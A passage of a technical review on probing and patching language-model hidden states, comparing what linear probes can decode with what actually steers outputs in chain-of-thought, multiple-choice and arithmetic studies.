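After 1,000 steps, the largest model's outputs barely beat guessing on these tasks, so the near-perfect probe probably reads a simple property of the prompt that the model has not yet learned to use. Xun takes the missing effect as evidence that a good direction for reading may be a poor one for steering, but not as proof that steering is impossible. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar result in Pythia-1.4B. An association stated in the prompt became steadily easier to decode during training, but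 the directions that affect the output did not clearly become more aligned with it.

Information can also affect the output without being readable. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments by Nadaf with function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. In 5 of 72 combinations of model and task, the vectors steered the output even though the logit lens, a tuned lens and a small neural probe could not decode the answer. A low point in a layer profile therefore doesn't show that the layer is irrelevant.

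Some information that probes can read seems not to reach the output at all. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), linear probes judged whether candidate answers to planning problems were valid with an average accuracy of 66%, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. This 16-point difference is stronger evidence than the share of cases where the probe was right and the output wrong, which was 25% to 30% on three tasks. If a model is wrong half the time, a probe that guesses at random will be right where the model is wrong in 25% of all cases.

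### Patching a chain of thought into a direct answer

When a patch succeeds, researchers still have to work out what it transferred. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, 2026) gave each GSM8K problem to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice, asking once for a chain of thought and once for only the answer. They copied the hidden state of one token in the chain to the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

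With the direct prompt alone, Llama solved 8.7% of the problems and Qwen solved 19.8%. For more than 99% of the problems, at least one patch produced the right answer, often even when the chain itself had ended in a wrong one. However, a typical Llama chain has 179 tokens, and patching each one at every other layer allows almost 2,900 attempts per problem, so the success rate of individual patches is more informative.

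| Layers patched | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| Best single layer | 32.7% (layer 17 of 32) | 35.3% (layer 28 of 28) |

Layer 17 is also where Cho and colleagues found the correctness of supplied answers most readable in the same Llama model. This may be a coincidence, since readability differs by only 1.4 points between middle and late layers.

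Many patches may work by switching the model back to step-by-step reasoning rather than by transferring a finished answer. A finished answer should transfer best from tokens near the end of the chain, but Llama's success rate fell from 33.6% in the first quarter of the chain to 22.0% in the last. Patches from verbs also succeeded much more often (41.8%) than patches from the results of calculations (19.2%). After patches from verbs and names, the model often wrote out its reasoning, although the prompt had asked for only the answer. Some of the effect also comes from disturbing the direct run. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer.

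Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks and three late layers of the same two models in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). They labeled a state "recovering" if patching it into the direct run produced the right answer, and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of states recovered the answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Linear probes predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 at layer 29 of 32 in Llama and 0.80 at layer 25 of 28 in Qwen.

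This target differs from the correctness of the model's answer. The label belongs to one hidden state and depends on what the remaining layers do with it in a different run. A chain can contain both recovering and failed states, whether or not its final answer is right. A failed state may still contain the answer. Without a patch, the direct prompt solved 46% of the questions with Llama and 52% with Qwen, so patching lowered accuracy on average. The probe may partly detect which states disrupt the direct run.

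The researchers also used the labels to build a direction for each question. If *c*⁺ is the average of its recovering states and *c*⁻ the average of its failed states, the direction is

*d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5*c*⁻

Rotating the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along *d*, while keeping its length, raised accuracy to 85% with Llama and 86% with Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% for a normal chain of thought. Averaging the directions within each task eliminated the improvement, leaving accuracy at 46% and 50%.

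The directions contain information about the right answer because the researchers used that answer to label the states. If the right answer to a question is "yes", the recovering states are those that make the model output "yes", and their average will tend to have the same effect whether or not the model had encoded the right answer. The gains on multi-step arithmetic are harder to explain this way, since a number is difficult to guess and Llama generated about 55 tokens of working.

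The failure of shared directions suggests another explanation for the weak steering results in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which used one direction for all problems. If each question needs a different change, a shared direction would fail even if the hidden states contained enough information to correct the answer.

### Choosing an option before choosing its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to decide which option is right and find its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used school science questions and simple questions that state an object's colour and then ask for it. Each prompt listed four options and ended with "Answer: (", so the models had to give a letter immediately.

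Linear probes identified the winning option in the middle layers at the line break after the last option. At the tokens of the answer prompt, the same information stayed weak until the late layers, where it became sharply stronger. The researchers then shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, and tested the probes without retraining. At the line break, the probes still identified the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, late-layer probes identified the letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to choose the content first and bind it to a letter later.

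Many layer profiles for multiple-choice questions, including those of Wang and colleagues, come only from the last prompt token. A late rise at that token may show when the answer letter becomes available, even if the model chose the answer's content in the middle layers at an earlier token.

To test whether the readable information affects the answer, Wong and colleagues changed either the letters or the contents of a prompt, then copied parts of the original hidden states into the changed run. They measured how far this restored the original answer's logit ℓ:

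faithfulness = (ℓ after patching − ℓ in the changed run) / (ℓ in the original run − ℓ in the changed run)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the logit completely. Patching only the part of the hidden state used by the winner probe had a negligible effect at the line break after the options, but the effect rose sharply at the opening bracket, just before the answer. So the probe can read the choice well before that part of the hidden state controls the letter.

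Patches at the line breaks after individual options had much larger effects. For these patches, the researchers used a probe for whether a single option was right, and matched the original and changed options by either content or letter.

| Part copied | Matched by | Llama, letters changed | Llama, contents changed | Qwen, letters changed | Qwen, contents changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction only | Content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
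| Probe direction only | Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Full hidden state | Content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Full hidden state | Letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Early hidden states can therefore affect the answer, even though changing the state after the last option along the winner probe's direction has almost no effect. After such an edit, later tokens may still get the evidence from the individual options. The edit can also miss information that the full state carries. When options were matched by content, editing the state along the probe direction had almost no effect or a negative one, while copying the full state restored at least 70% of the logit difference.

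### Do answers form before or during the chain of thought?

Two versions of an arithmetic study reached opposite conclusions about when a model computes its intermediate results. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", which the model solves by writing out B = 5 and then A = 6. A linear probe predicted the value of each variable at every token and layer. The nine models came from the Qwen2.5, Yi, Llama and Mistral families, and none was a reasoning model. Most of the models solved nearly all the problems, so the correct value was almost always the one the model would write.

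The preprint *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) concluded that models solve one-step parts of a problem before they begin the chain of thought. The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the necessary calculations happen while the model writes the chain of thought. The table gives the best probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B before the chain begins.

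| Value predicted | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one step | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, which takes two steps | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| A variable not needed for the answer | 99.1% | 43.7% |

For the published version, the researchers made sure that no calculation appeared in both the training and the test data. Otherwise, a probe can memorise that the digits 2 and 3 go with 5 and so do the addition itself. This precaution is the most likely reason for the drop. The remaining 50.5% is well above chance, so the hidden states may contain some information about the sum, but a linear probe could not read it reliably from any layer.

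In a patching experiment in the preprint, the researchers changed one digit in the problem and copied the resulting hidden states of two tokens into the original run, from layer 12 upwards. The final answer changed in all 2,000 problems when the model then wrote its own chain, and in none when it was forced to use the original chain. By the paper's token numbering, one of the two tokens was the changed digit itself, so the patch may have transferred the digit rather than a finished sum. Either way, the patch affected the answer through the text the model wrote.

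In the published version, Kudo and colleagues patched hidden states for one equation and four layers at a time and kept the surrounding text fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the final answer depended strongly on hidden states in the chain and very little on those in the question. When the model wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it relied on the "B = 5" it had just written and not on the earlier "B = 2 + 3". Keeping the text fixed blocks any effect the question would have by changing the chain, so the question's weak effect is consistent with the preprint's patching results.

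Llama-3.2-3B made more mistakes than the other models. When it wrote a wrong value, the probe had often decoded the right one a few tokens earlier, so a correct intermediate result can be decodable even when the model doesn't write it.

### Interventions on reasoning models

Nearly all of these interventions used models that had no training in long reasoning.

| Study | Intervention | Models |
|---|---|---|
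| *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Steering, removal and patching | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | Patching | Two instruction-tuned models |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Patching and rotation | The same two models |
| Wong and colleagues | Patching | One instruction-tuned model and Qwen3-8B, a hybrid that had to answer at once |
| Kudo and colleagues | Patching | Models without long-reasoning training |
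| Xun | Steering | Base models |
| Phan and colleagues | Steering | Qwen3-4B and three distilled reasoning models |

Deng's transplantation test, which confirmed that middle layers can favour a wrong answer, also used single-word answers without a chain of thought. Phan and colleagues steered reasoning models, but they studied recovery from errors that another model had inserted into the trace, so their results may not apply to mistakes a model makes itself. Early stopping doesn't show that a reasoning model uses the signal, because an outside program uses it to stop the model.

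A more direct test would steer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B just after it states an intermediate answer, at one layer at a time, and count how often it goes back to check. Random directions of the same length would be the control, as in Xun's experiments. If steering to make a right answer look wrong led to more checking at layer 12 but not at layer 28, the model would probably be using the signal somewhere between those layers. The same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would show whether reasoning training changes how a model uses the signal as well as how easily a probe can read it.
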